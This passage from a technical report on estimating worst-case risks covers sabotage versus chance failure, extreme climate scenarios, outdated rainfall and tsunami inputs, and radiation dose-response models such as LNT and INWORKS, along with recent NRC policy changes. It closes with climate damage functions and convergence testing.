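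The frequencies used for screening describe equipment that fails by chance. If a reactor has three independent backup pumps, and each fails one time in a thousand, all three fail together one time in a billion. A saboteur who can reach all three might succeed one time in ten. For a deliberate act, the probability of a scenario is closer to

$$P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{this scenario is chosen} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{choice})$$

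The middle term is the main difference from an accident, because an attacker may choose a scenario for the harm it would cause. The attacker's choice can also depend on the analysis itself. If a plant protects only against scenarios above the threshold, a well-informed attacker has a reason to pick one below it, so a scenario's low estimated probability can make it more likely.

An analyst can avoid removing many of these scenarios by assuming that someone attempts an attack, ranking the scenarios by feasibility and harm, and reporting the harm for each. The chance of an attempt remains unknown, but it no longer determines which scenarios are calculated. The same problem arises in modeling how people might misuse AI.

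### The dispute over extreme climate scenarios

Climate researchers disagree about whether their field studies the worst cases too little or too much. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected catastrophic outcomes, including the effects of high warming on societies. Florian Jehn and colleagues had earlier found that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) mentioned warming of at least 3 degrees Celsius less often than its probability would justify.

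The political scientist Pielke (2025), in *What is a “Worst Case” Climate Scenario?*, makes nearly the opposite complaint about RCP8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Actual emissions are already well below its path, and the gap is growing. To catch up, they would now have to grow even faster than RCP8.5 assumed. Pielke therefore considers the scenario impossible and objects that researchers kept using it. He was partly answering the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who had dismissed similar criticism from the Trump administration by saying that use of the scenario had shifted considerably since the IPCC's last assessment in 2021.

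Pielke disputes this by counting articles on Google Scholar that use RCP8.5. He found 17,000 from 2018 to 2021 and 16,900 from 2022 to 2025. He published the count in June 2025, before the second period ended, so use per year had not fallen. But the count doesn't distinguish studies that present RCP8.5 as the likely future from those that use it as a stress test, so Hausfather's claim could still be true of how researchers describe the scenario.

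More generally, Pielke objects that "worst case" in this field usually means the most extreme scenario in the database. He knows of no systematic attempt to find out whether that scenario is plausible, or whether a worse one might be. It is also unclear what "worst" refers to, because RCP8.5 combines high warming with a very rich world, and a poorer world with less warming might suffer more.

Kemp and Pielke can both be right, because emissions and warming are different quantities. Suppose a moderate emissions path leads to 2.7 degrees of warming under the best estimate of climate sensitivity. If sensitivity is 50 percent higher, the same emissions lead to about 4 degrees. Ruling out RCP8.5 removes one way to reach 4 degrees but not this one. In reactor terms, RCP8.5 is an implausible source term, while a sensitive climate is more like an uncertain dose-response model.

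The modellers preparing simulations for the IPCC's next assessment have chosen seven new scenarios, ranging from very low to high emissions. Even the highest has lower emissions than RCP8.5, the old extreme, which they now regard as implausible. This addresses much of Pielke's complaint, but it could worsen the problem Kemp raised. Researchers who combine the new high scenario with only an average climate response will cover less of the upper range of warming than they did with RCP8.5.

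## Outdated input data

The inputs to a risk estimate describe the world as it was when they were measured. Sandia's 1982 study, for example, used the 1970 census. Most inputs change slowly, but a change that hardly affects a typical outcome can make a rare one several times as likely.

### Why a small shift matters most in the tail

Suppose the height of each year's worst flood follows a bell curve, and the whole curve has moved up by half a standard deviation since engineers last measured it. A level that used to be *z* standard deviations above the average is now *z* − 0.5 above it. The table shows how much more often floods now exceed the old levels. The last column shows what happens if the average stays the same and the standard deviation grows by 10 percent instead.

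| Old chance per year | New chance after the shift | Times as likely | Times as likely with a 10% wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 30 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 210 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,550 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

The ratio grows because a bell curve falls more and more steeply away from its centre. At the old level *z*, the new curve is higher than the old one by a factor of

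$$e^{\,0.5z - 0.125}$$

which increases with *z*. Someone who checks the old data against a few recent years will see mostly ordinary floods, where the change is hardest to notice.

Flood heights all rise by half a standard deviation, so a town that knows about the shift can restore its old level of protection by raising its flood wall by that amount, whether it planned for the 1-in-100 flood or the 1-in-10,000 flood.

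If harm instead follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, outdated data still make the estimated chance of extreme harm too low, but by the same factor at every level in the tail. With an exponent of 2, for example, if every outcome becomes 20 percent worse, the chance of exceeding any such level rises by a factor of 1.2², or 1.44.

### Rainfall tables

American engineers design storm drains and other infrastructure with rainfall tables from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which cover 19 durations from five minutes to 60 days. According to WVXU's *What is a 1,000-year storm and why does it matter?* (2026), the tables' values for a 1,000-year storm in Cincinnati, which has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring each year, are 4.83 inches of rain in three hours or 7.46 inches in a day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission points out that the current tables, called Atlas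 14, stop at the 1,000-year storm, so a reactor analyst who needs a value for the 10,000-year storm has to extrapolate.

To make the tables, meteorologists find the most rain each gauge recorded in each year for each duration. They check these readings, pool the records of gauges in the same region, fit a curve to estimate rarer storms, and interpolate between gauges. The age of the tables varies by state. The National Weather Service's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) dates the volume for Ohio and Indiana to 2004 and the one for Texas to 2018, and lists no volume for Washington or Oregon. These differences arose partly because states and agencies usually had to pay for the studies they wanted, according to the Water Environment Federation's *A look at the U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Atlas*.

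The records also have gaps, and a missing extreme can change the estimates considerably. The National Weather Service is now searching old documents for missing extremes. In Murfreesboro, North Carolina, an observer measured 11.10 inches of rain during Hurricane Floyd in 1999, but the archive listed it as 1.10. Some errors and gaps are more likely to lower estimates of extreme rainfall than to raise them, because a flood that damages a gauge removes one of the largest readings.

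For decades, most places in Texas used rainfall estimates from a 1961 national atlas. The 2018 update raised the benchmark rainfall west of San Antonio by 30 to 40 percent, according to KEDT's *Latest Precipitation Models Still Seem to Underestimate Risk* (2026). Estimates also rose steeply near Houston, because the new data included several very large storms. One was Hurricane Harvey in 2017, which brought the heaviest rainfall ever recorded in the United States.

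The new tables may also be too low. The rain that flooded the Guadalupe River in 2025 counted as a 1,000-year event, as did the four-day rainfall totals in the towns of Uvalde and Sabinal in July 2026. Matthew Berg, a scientist at a Houston risk-management firm, told KEDT that the tables appear to underestimate the risk and that these storms will push the next estimates up again.

Two such storms in two years are weaker evidence than they seem. Each of the 19 durations has its own 1,000-year storm, so the yearly chance of at least one at a given gauge is between 0.1 and 1.9 percent. If that chance were 0.5 percent, a state with 100 widely separated towns would see one every two years on average, even if the tables were accurate. To test whether the tables are too low, one would have to count these storms across all gauges and compare the total with the expected number.

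It's also unclear how much of the 2018 increase reflects a change in the climate. Berg said that old accounts of floods suggest the risk was always higher than the models showed. John Nielsen-Gammon, the Texas state climatologist, expects climate change to raise the values but thinks better measurements may explain part of the jump near San Antonio. To the extent that they do, the old table was wrong from the start because it came from a small sample. Irizarry-Ortiz (2026), in *Development of projected depth-duration-frequency curves*, projects that climate change will multiply Florida's design rainfall by a median factor of 1.04 to 1.18 for 2020 to 2059. Because this projection is for Florida rather than Texas, it is only weak evidence that warming alone didn't cause a revision of 30 to 40 percent.

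A modest change in rainfall can have a large effect on probabilities. In *Midwest is overwhelmed by rainfall caused by rising temps* (Sommer, 2026), Indiana's state climatologist, Beth Hall, says that a 100-year event of 20 years ago might now be a 50-year event. On a bell curve, a shift of only about a quarter of a standard deviation would produce that change, and it would also make a 10,000-year event nearly three times as likely. Rainfall doesn't follow a bell curve, so the real figure could be quite different.

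The largest recorded storm can also understate the worst case. NASA's *Volunteer Measures Record Louisiana Rainfall* (2026) reports that a volunteer in Louisiana measured 29.06 inches of rain in less than 12 hours in June 2026. The state's 24-hour record, set in 1962, was 22.00 inches. A NOAA committee still had to verify the new reading, but if it is correct, plans based on the old record assumed about a quarter too little rain.

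### The replacement for Atlas 14

Atlas 14 assumes that extreme rainfall does not change over time. NOAA is dropping this assumption in Atlas 15, the successor to Atlas 14. The first volume will estimate today's risk while allowing for trends in past observations, and the second will use climate models to project the estimates to 2100. Engineers could then design a drain for the rain expected late in its life.

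The Atlas 15 project has run late. *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*, from the floodplain managers' association ASFPM, reported an early timeline with preliminary estimates for the lower 48 states due in 2025. The delay in the title was a pause of about a month that year, when the Trump administration stopped contracts for the work. By May 2026, the National Weather Service expected to release the preliminary estimates by September. They must then go through public review, and Atlas 14 remains the national standard until NOAA publishes the final version.

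### The tsunami estimate for Fukushima Daiichi

Most old inputs stay in use because nobody has calculated a replacement, but the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had a newer figure for almost three years and didn't act on it.

The Fukushima Daiichi plant had defences against a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres. In 2008 its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima, similar to one that had struck farther north in 1896, would cause a tsunami of 8.4 to 15.7 metres. According to Japan Press Weekly (2011), TEPCO said it had done nothing because it needed to check the calculation. It told the regulator about the result four days before the disaster.

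The earthquake of 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0, according to the Japanese government's Investigation Committee. TEPCO reported in *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* that marks on the buildings showed the water had reached 14 to 15 metres above the plant's reference level and stood 4 to 5 metres deep around most of the seaward side of the main buildings.

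These measurements imply that the main buildings stood on ground about 10 metres high. An 8.4-metre tsunami would have flooded the 4-metre-high ground by the sea but might not have reached the main buildings. A 15.7-metre tsunami would have put them under more than 5 metres of water. The 2008 result therefore did not show whether the main buildings would flood, which was a good reason to check it. But even the lowest figure was nearly 3 metres above what the plant could withstand.

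TEPCO's 2008 calculation came close to the real wave height partly by luck, because it assumed much too small an earthquake. The actual magnitude 9.0 earthquake released about 11 times as much energy as the magnitude 8.3 earthquake in the calculation.

TEPCO's doubts about the new estimate were reasonable, because it had based the estimate on an earthquake from one stretch of coast and assumed that a similar one could happen off another. Its mistake was to keep relying on the old figure of 5.7 metres in the meantime, even though that figure needed proof too. Some precautions, such as putting backup power on higher ground, did not depend on knowing the exact tsunami height.

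Later inquiries mostly blamed how TEPCO handled risk. The Japanese parliament's investigation found a "distortion of risk management" at the company (International House of Japan, 2026). A 2014 report by the US National Research Council called the lack of a strong safety culture an important contributing factor. In 2012 INPO, an organisation of American nuclear operators, had stressed the importance of questioning assumptions and thought that doing so might have helped TEPCO deal with the tsunami. This is easier to say after a disaster, but the 2008 calculation had cast doubt on the right assumption in time. There was no rule for what to do about an alarming result while someone checked it.

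### The price of a unit of radiation dose

Some old inputs have no effect on the estimated harm but do affect whether anyone acts on it. When the NRC considers a new safety requirement, it compares the cost with the harm avoided, and to do this it puts a dollar value on each person-rem of radiation. A person-rem is a dose of one rem (a hundredth of a sievert) to one person, or the same total spread over many people. The value comes from a simple multiplication:

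$$\text{dollars per person-rem} = \text{value of a statistical life} \times \text{health risk per person-rem}$$

The value of a statistical life is the total that many people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death. Before 1995, the NRC used $1,000 per person-rem to cover damage to both health and property. The NRC (1995) raised the figure to $2,000 and limited it to health. According to a later NRC revision, the $2,000 came from multiplying $3 million per life by a risk of 7.3 in 10,000 per person-rem, which gives $2,190, and rounding to the nearest thousand.

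The revision uses a value of $9 million per life and arrives at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. These numbers imply a risk of about 5.8 in 10,000, which is lower than the old one, although the old figure may have covered more kinds of harm than cancer deaths. The whole increase therefore comes from the higher value assigned to a life.

Suppose a safety measure would prevent an accident that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would expose the public to 20 million person-rem. On average the measure avoids 200 person-rem a year, or 4,000 over 20 years. Without discounting, the benefit is

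$$4{,}000 \times \$2{,}000 = \$8\text{ million} \qquad\text{or}\qquad 4{,}000 \times \$5{,}200 = \$20.8\text{ million}$$

If the measure costs $15 million, it fails the test with the old value and passes with the new one. The difference is smaller in a full analysis, which also counts the property saved. If health and property each made up half of the benefit under the old value, the new value would raise the total by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.6.

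Inflation accounts for part of the increase, since $2,000 in 1995 was worth about $3,100 in 2014. After adjusting for inflation, the value still rose by about two-thirds. NRC staff completed a final report with the new value in September 2016, but the NRC (2022) did not issue it until February 2022, when the 1995 value was 26 years old.

### Recent weather or more weather

MACCS assumes that future weather will resemble past weather, so Clayton and colleagues prefer recent records. The program uses one year of weather data at a time, which covers all the seasons but may not represent how rainfall and wind vary between years. Clayton and colleagues note that analysts may therefore have to repeat the calculation with data from several different years.

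Analysts estimating the tail can face a choice between recent data and plentiful data. Suppose an analyst is estimating how much rain falls in a 10-year storm, and rainfall has a power-law tail with an exponent of 4. By the formula given earlier for the error of a percentile, a century of records, with about 10 such storms, gives an error of about 8 percent. The latest 25 years contain only two or three such storms, which doubles the error to 16 percent. If storms have become 10 percent heavier over the century, the estimate from the full record is also about 5 percent too low for today's climate, but the full record is still the better choice. The two records would be about equally good if storms had become 40 percent heavier.

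An estimate from the short record is as likely to be too high as too low, while one from the long record tends to be too low. Fitting a trend to the whole record, as Atlas 15 does, can in principle reduce both errors if the trend has roughly the shape the analyst assumed.

Data also goes out of date faster when the thing it measures changes quickly. A rainfall record may stay usable for decades, while a measurement of what AI systems can do may be out of date within months.

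### Reasons to keep an old input

Many old inputs remain in use because nobody rechecked them. The NRC published *Technical Bases for Consequence Analyses Using MACCS (MELCOR Accident Consequence Code System)* in 2022 to give users updated values. It says that many users start with the values from a sample problem that came with the program. The original 1990 user's guide told users they were responsible for checking the inputs, but users can easily mistake a number supplied with official software for a recommendation.

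Old inputs are useful for comparison. If an analyst replaces the population data, weather data and program at once, nobody can tell which change affected the result. The 1989 comparison of CRAC2 and MACCS limited this problem by changing only the program and its supplied values. Shared inputs also let analysts compare plants. Analysts can keep these benefits by running the old inputs once for comparison and using current ones for the estimate itself.

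Some old datasets can be safer to use than new ones because users have had years to find the mistakes. But mistakes in extreme values can last a long time, since few calculations depend on any single extreme reading. The wrong figure for Hurricane Floyd stayed in the archive for more than 25 years.

Newer data can also lower estimates of extreme events. When NOAA updated its rainfall estimates for Idaho, Montana and Wyoming in 2024, a National Weather Service map showed that the estimate for the 100-year, six-hour storm had fallen in some places and risen in others. Where it fell, an engineer who had added a safety margin for the age of the old table would have raised an estimate that was already too high.

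## Outdated dose-response models

Like the census and weather data used in a consequence calculation, the dose-response models applied at the end go out of date. This happens as scientists learn more about people who were exposed in the past. Analysts use separate formulas for early deaths and cancer because the two depend on dose in very different ways.

### Early deaths

A large enough dose of radiation destroys the bone marrow and kills within weeks. MACCS calculates the risk with a hazard function:

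$$r = 1 - e^{-H}, \qquad H = \ln 2 \times \left(\frac{D}{D_{50}}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here *r* is a person's risk of dying, *D* is the dose, *D*<sub>50</sub> is the dose that kills half of those who receive it, and β sets how steeply the risk rises. If *D* equals *D*<sub>50</sub>, *H* is ln 2 and the risk is one half. The usual value of β for bone marrow in MACCS is 5.

CRAC2 instead used connected straight lines from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Its half-lethal dose was 5.1 sieverts, while MACCS used 4.5 for good hospital care and 3.8 for poorer care. The table uses the MACCS formula for all three values, so it shows only the effect of changing the half-lethal dose, not CRAC2's exact curve.

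| Dose (sieverts) | Half-lethal dose 5.1 | Half-lethal dose 4.5 | Half-lethal dose 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 5% | 9% | 19% |
| 4 | 19% | 32% | 59% |
| 5 | 47% | 69% | 94% |
| 6 | 79% | 95% | 99.9% |

In the last column, going from 3 to 4 sieverts triples the risk. Well below the half-lethal dose, the risk rises with the fifth power of the dose, so a dose estimate that is 10 percent too low makes the risk estimate about 41 percent too low. Small errors in modeling the plume or the evacuation therefore affect estimates of early deaths much more than estimates of cancer.

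The choice of half-lethal dose matters most for people who receive intermediate doses. Lowering it from 5.1 to 3.8 sieverts quadruples the risk of death at 3 sieverts, but at 6 sieverts most people die with either value. The 1989 comparison by Jow and colleagues, which ran MACCS for both levels of medical care, gives some idea of the overall effect at Indian Point. Lowering the half-lethal dose from 4.5 to 3.8 sieverts doubles the risk at 3 sieverts, but it raised mean early fatalities by only 21 percent, from 197 to 238. Most of the people who died in that calculation had probably received doses far above the lethal level. If deaths respond in the same proportion across the whole range from 5.1 to 3.8 sieverts, the full reduction would add about 40 percent.

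That estimate is for the mean. The half-lethal dose should fall as the number of victims rises, because hospitals might be able to give good care to a few hundred people with radiation sickness, but not to tens of thousands. An analyst who uses one value for every weather trial will therefore tend to understate the peak, even if that value is right for a typical accident.

Time matters too, because people can survive a larger dose if it is spread out. MACCS handles this by dividing the dose in each period by the half-lethal dose for that period and adding up the results:

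$$\frac{D}{D_{50}} \;\text{ becomes }\; \sum_t \frac{D_t}{D_{50,t}}$$

Suppose the half-lethal dose is 3.8 sieverts on the first day and twice that over the following week. Someone who receives 2 sieverts in each period has a 19 percent risk of death, the same as someone who receives 3 sieverts on the first day. If all 4 sieverts came on the first day, the risk would be 59 percent. The shortest period in a standard MACCS run is one day, so the program may underestimate the harm from substances that decay within hours.

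### The straight line from dose to cancer

For cancer, most regulators use the linear no-threshold model. It assumes that the extra risk is proportional to the dose and that no dose is too small to count. Only the collective dose matters, which is the sum of everyone's doses in person-sieverts:

$$\text{cancer deaths} = \frac{\text{collective dose} \times \text{deaths per person-sievert}}{\text{reduction factor}}$$

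The reduction factor is there because the main evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, who received their doses almost instantly. Many radiation scientists think that a small or slow dose does less harm per sievert, since cells have time to repair themselves. One way to express this is a linear-quadratic model, in which the risk is

$$aD + bD^2$$

At very low doses the squared term vanishes and the risk per sievert is *a*. At a dose *D* it is *a* + *bD*. A straight line drawn from zero to the data at *D* would therefore overstate the risk of very small doses by a factor of

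$$1 + \frac{b}{a}D$$

If *b*/*a* is 1 per sievert and the data come from people who received about 1 sievert, the reduction factor is 2.

The factor can affect the tail differently from the mean. Lyman used MACCS2 with a factor of 2 that halves the risk per sievert only at low doses. In mild weather, nearly everyone's dose is low enough for the reduction. If rain washes the plume out over a city, many doses may be too high for it, and deaths per sievert can be up to twice as high. This might explain part of the gap between Lyman's mean and peak for cancer. However, CRAC2 usually applied its own reduction, so it is unclear how much this effect contributed to the rise in the peak since 1982.

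### Cancer coefficients from 1975 to 2006

The Reactor Safety Study offered two cancer models. One was a straight line from an early report by the US National Academies, and the other, the "central estimate", lowered the risk for doses received slowly. According to Jow and colleagues, CRAC2 users typically chose the central estimate.

In 1991 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body whose advice most countries follow, published much higher risk estimates. By then, researchers had recalculated the bomb survivors' doses, and more of the survivors had reached the ages at which cancer is common. Lyman, who used these recommendations, gives the risk as 0.1 deaths per person-sievert, halved for low doses. He puts the CRAC2 figures at a quarter of that, which implies 0.025 deaths per person-sievert, or 0.0125 if halved for low doses.

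The National Academies' 2006 report, BEIR VII, lowered the reduction factor to 1.5. It estimated that if 100,000 Americans each received 0.1 sieverts, about 570 would die of cancer as a result, or 0.057 deaths per person-sievert. The NRC's current dollar value for radiation dose is based on almost the same risk.

The coefficient therefore rose about fourfold between CRAC2 and 1991, then hardly changed for fifteen years. A safety analyst who replaced an old value in 1992 would have had little reason to update it again in 2006.

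### Following 310,000 nuclear workers

All these figures rely heavily on data from the bomb survivors. The International Nuclear Workers Study, or INWORKS, measures the effect of small doses received over many years. It pools records of workers in France, Britain and the United States who wore radiation badges and had worked in the industry for at least a year. Richardson (2015) reported on 308,297 workers, of whom 17,957 had died of solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood and related tissues).

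Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, followed nearly the same group for about ten more years. They now had 309,932 workers and 28,089 deaths from solid cancer. They fitted the model

$$\text{death rate} = \text{baseline rate} \times (1 + \beta Z)$$

where *Z* is a worker's total dose up to ten years earlier and β is the excess relative rate. (This β is unrelated to the one in the hazard function.) They measured dose in grays, and for the radiation in this study one gray is about one sievert. They compared workers of the same country, age, sex, birth decade, type of job and length of employment, since all of these affect cancer rates.

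The rate of death from solid cancer rose by 52 percent per gray, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 27 to 77 percent. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *INWORKS* gives 47 percent as the 2015 figure and 44 percent for the latest analysis of atomic bomb survivors.

The average worker with a recorded dose had received 0.021 grays, which raises the death rate by about 1 percent. If the workers who died had typical doses, radiation caused roughly 300 of the 28,089 deaths. An effect that small could easily come from something else, such as heavier smoking among workers with higher doses. Richardson and colleagues therefore left out lung cancer, which reduced the estimate only slightly, to 46 percent. They also found no clear link between dose and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low doses of radiation are not known to cause. These checks make smoking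 an unlikely explanation for most of the result, though they are indirect.

The estimate was higher when they included only the part of the data with small total doses:

| Range of total dose (grays) | Increase in death rate per gray | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| Up to 0.2 | 97% | 55% to 139% |
| Up to 0.1 | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| Up to 0.05 | 138% | 20% to 260% |
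| Up to 0.02 | 130% | −133% to 406% |

This is the opposite of the assumption behind a reduction factor. But the intervals overlap, and curved models fitted the full data only modestly better than a straight line, so the evidence for a steeper slope at low doses is weak.

### The same collective dose under each estimate

The hypothetical release in the first section gave a million people 0.02 sieverts each, or 20,000 person-sieverts. Applying INWORKS to it requires converting a percentage increase into deaths. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, according to a BEIR VII figure in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a proposed rule of July 2026. Multiplying the increase, 0.52, by 0.20 gives about 0.10 deaths per person-sievert. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate from adult workers, most of them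 men, to people of all ages, and it leaves out leukaemia.

| Source of the estimate | Deaths per person-sievert | Deaths from the release |
|---|---|---|
| CRAC2, as implied by Lyman | 0.0125 | 250 |
| Recommendations of 1991, halved | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| Recommendations of 1991, not halved | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| National Academies, 2006 | 0.057 | 1,140 |
| INWORKS, 2015 | 0.09 | 1,900 |
| INWORKS, 2023, all doses | 0.10 | 2,100 |
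| INWORKS, 2023, up to 0.1 grays | 0.22 | 4,500 |

The 2023 result has a confidence interval of about 1,100 to 3,100 deaths, and even the lower end is more than four times the CRAC2 figure. The last row, with an interval of 1,800 to 7,200, is best treated as a test of how bad things could be, not as a replacement coefficient.

### A rise of a third or a factor of four

Jow and colleagues found that switching from CRAC2 to MACCS raised mean cancer deaths at Indian Point by only about a third, which seems to conflict with Lyman's factor of four. The results differ mainly because Jow and colleagues published in 1989, two years before the recommendations that Lyman used, when MACCS had a linear-quadratic model from an earlier review.

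Lyman's factor compares two coefficients, while the one-third increase is the combined effect of every change in the program, including some that lowered the doses. For example, CRAC2 checked the dose from contaminated ground and the dose from breathing stirred-up dust separately against the limit for living in an area. MACCS checked their sum, so it kept people off more land, which should have reduced the number of cancers. The new cancer model may therefore have raised the risk per sievert by more than a third, with changes like this one offsetting part of the increase.

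An analyst could reasonably have concluded in 1989 that updating the cancer model made little difference, but that conclusion was out of date by 1991.

### What a threshold does to the tail

Some scientists think that doses below a certain level cause no cancer at all. The NRC's SOARCA study of severe accidents ran its calculations with three cancer models, which Bixler and colleagues describe:

- the linear no-threshold model
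- a model that ignores any year in which the dose is below 0.0062 sieverts, the average American's yearly dose from natural and medical sources
- a model that ignores any year below 0.05 sieverts, unless the lifetime dose exceeds 0.1 sieverts

The table applies each to a million people, using 0.05 deaths per person-sievert throughout. It assumes that if a year's dose exceeds the threshold, the whole dose counts, not just the excess.

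| Cancer model | 0.02 sieverts in one year | 0.002 sieverts a year for ten years | 0.1 sieverts in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Threshold of 0.0062 a year | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Threshold of 0.05 a year | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

The models give completely different results for the milder cases but the same result for the worst one. A threshold can therefore cut the mean harm sharply while hardly changing the peak, provided that most victims in the worst weather receive high doses. If the peak comes from tiny doses to tens of millions of people, a threshold could remove most of it.

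The evidence is also firmer at high doses. The International Commission on Radiological Protection finds that cancer risk among the atomic bomb survivors is proportional to dose down to about 0.1 grays. Below that, other causes of cancer make any effect increasingly hard to detect. The dispute over low doses therefore matters less for a city under heavy fallout than for a region with light contamination.

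### The dispute over low doses

Cells detect and repair damaged DNA, and a small dose may even stimulate their defences, so some people believe that the linear model overstates the harm. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions asking it to stop basing its standards on the linear model. The petitioners argued that low doses are good for people, an idea known as hormesis, and asked the NRC to double the yearly limit for workers to 0.1 sieverts and apply the same limit to the public. The NRC denied the petitions in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific body supported using hormesis in regulation.

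A better argument is that studies can't reliably detect the effect of very small doses. If 0.02 sieverts adds a cancer death risk of 1 in 1,000 to a normal risk of 200 in 1,000, a study of 640,000 people would expect 128,000 cancer deaths without radiation and 640 more with it. Chance alone typically moves the 128,000 by about 320 either way, so the study would barely detect the extra deaths even if the normal rate were perfectly known. At ten times the dose, a study of 6,400 people would do as well. The INWORKS result for total doses up to 0.02 grays is consistent with this, since its confidence interval includes a benefit, no effect and an effect several times larger than the standard estimate.

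Others think current estimates are too low. Lyman argued in 2004 that radiation may cause as many deaths from heart disease and other illnesses as from cancer, which would double the total. He also cited experiments in which low doses did more harm than expected because irradiated cells affected their neighbours. The BMJ Group's *Findings should inform rules on workplace protection from low-dose radiation, say researchers* (2023) reports a narrower finding from the INWORKS researchers, who saw no sign that slow exposure causes less solid cancer per unit of dose.

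If slow exposure were half as harmful, the bomb survivors' 44 percent per gray would become 22 percent for the workers, just below the bottom of the INWORKS interval. Dividing by the 2006 report's factor of 1.5 instead would give 29 percent, just inside the interval. The comparison is imperfect because Japanese survivors and Western workers differ in age, sex and normal cancer rates, but it still makes halving the risk harder to justify than it was in 1991.

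The worker data are also evidence against the highest of the thresholds above. Among workers who received less than 0.05 grays over their whole career, deaths still rose with dose, though the interval barely excludes zero. A threshold of a few thousandths of a sievert remains possible. The NRC cites a 2020 review that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 0.01 sieverts.

A sensible worst-case estimate includes the linear model without a reduction factor as one case, alongside the standard estimate. The tail should reflect the chance that the standard coefficient is too low by a factor of two, just as the mean should reflect the chance that it is too high.

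### US policy since May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the rule that licensees keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). He also told the agency to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed limits with no duty to go lower. In the order, he criticised the existing model as lacking a "sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics. The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, has since dropped ALARA.

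The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its proposal on 15 July 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls it potentially the most significant change to these standards since 1991. However, the NRC kept its position on the science. It found no alternative to the linear model ready for regulatory use, and no scientific consensus on a threshold dose for cancer.

The NRC proposed replacing ALARA in its rules with a "graded approach", in which licensees must take stricter precautions as doses get closer to the limit. It argued that inspectors and companies had come to treat ALARA as a demand for every possible reduction, at great cost. In its own draft analysis, the NRC estimated that the whole rule would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year, although it could not quantify some of the benefits.

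NRC chairman Ho Nieh insisted that the exposure standards for workers and the public would stay the same, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026, Associated Press). The basic limits would, but licensees could apply for higher public limits in particular cases and average workers' doses over several years. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the agency was weakening its rules while confirming the science behind them.

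Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August. Speakers at a meeting covered by AIP expected final rules in November, but none had appeared by early December 2026. The proposal would change how much effort companies must make to avoid small doses, but it would give analysts no reason to lower the cancer coefficient in an accident model.

### Climate damage functions

Climate economists use a similar formula, called a damage function, to turn degrees of warming into lost income. They face the reverse of the cancer problem, because they have data on small temperature changes and must extrapolate to large ones. The economist William Nordhaus estimated the loss at about 0.24 percent of world output times the square of the warming in degrees Celsius, which is about 1 percent at 2 degrees and 8.5 percent at 6 degrees. Martin Weitzman proposed a function that also gives about 1 percent at 2 degrees,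 but 50 percent at 6. Observations at today's temperatures can't show which function is right, so the estimate of worst-case losses depends on which one is used.

The US government used such functions to calculate the social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Its main estimate was $51 until December 2023, when the Environmental Protection Agency raised it to $190. Much of the increase came from lowering the yearly discount rate from 3 to 2 percent, which gives more weight to future harm. But at 2.5 percent, a rate used in both sets of estimates, the figure still rose by 58 percent, from $76 to $120, because of newer damage functions and other updates, such as new climate and population projections.

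The new figure did not last long. In January 2025 Trump disbanded the group of agencies that had produced the earlier estimates and withdrew its work. In May the White House told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law required it. The government chose to leave the harm out rather than re-estimate it with better damage functions.

Newer damage estimates can also be too high. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz estimated in *Nature* that climate change would make the world 19 percent poorer by mid-century than it would otherwise be. Other researchers then found that the economic data for Uzbekistan were faulty, and that removing the country cut the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions from 62 to 23 percent. Kotz and colleagues withdrew the paper in December 2025. Their corrected estimate for mid-century was 17 percent,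 with a range of 6 to 31 percent instead of 11 to 29.

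## How to test whether a tail estimate is too low

An analyst can test a tail estimate by repeating the calculation, running a different model, changing one input at a time, or comparing the result with real accidents. Repeating the calculation is the easiest test but also the weakest, because it keeps all the original assumptions. Real accidents don't depend on those assumptions, but there have been too few to learn much from about the worst outcomes.

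### Repeating the calculation

A convergence test repeats a calculation with a new random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. If the result changes a lot, the sample was too small.

The SOARCA analysis of Peach Bottom used Latin hypercube sampling, which, for a sample of 1,000, divides the range of each uncertain input into 1,000 equally likely slices and draws once from each. Members of the NRC's advisory committee asked why the analysts had not used simple random sampling, so Sallaberry, Osborn and colleagues (2014), in *Convergence of the Uncertainty Results*, tried both. They fixed the release at a fairly high level, varied 350 other inputs, and ran three samples of 1,000 with each method. All six samples gave similar cancer risks.

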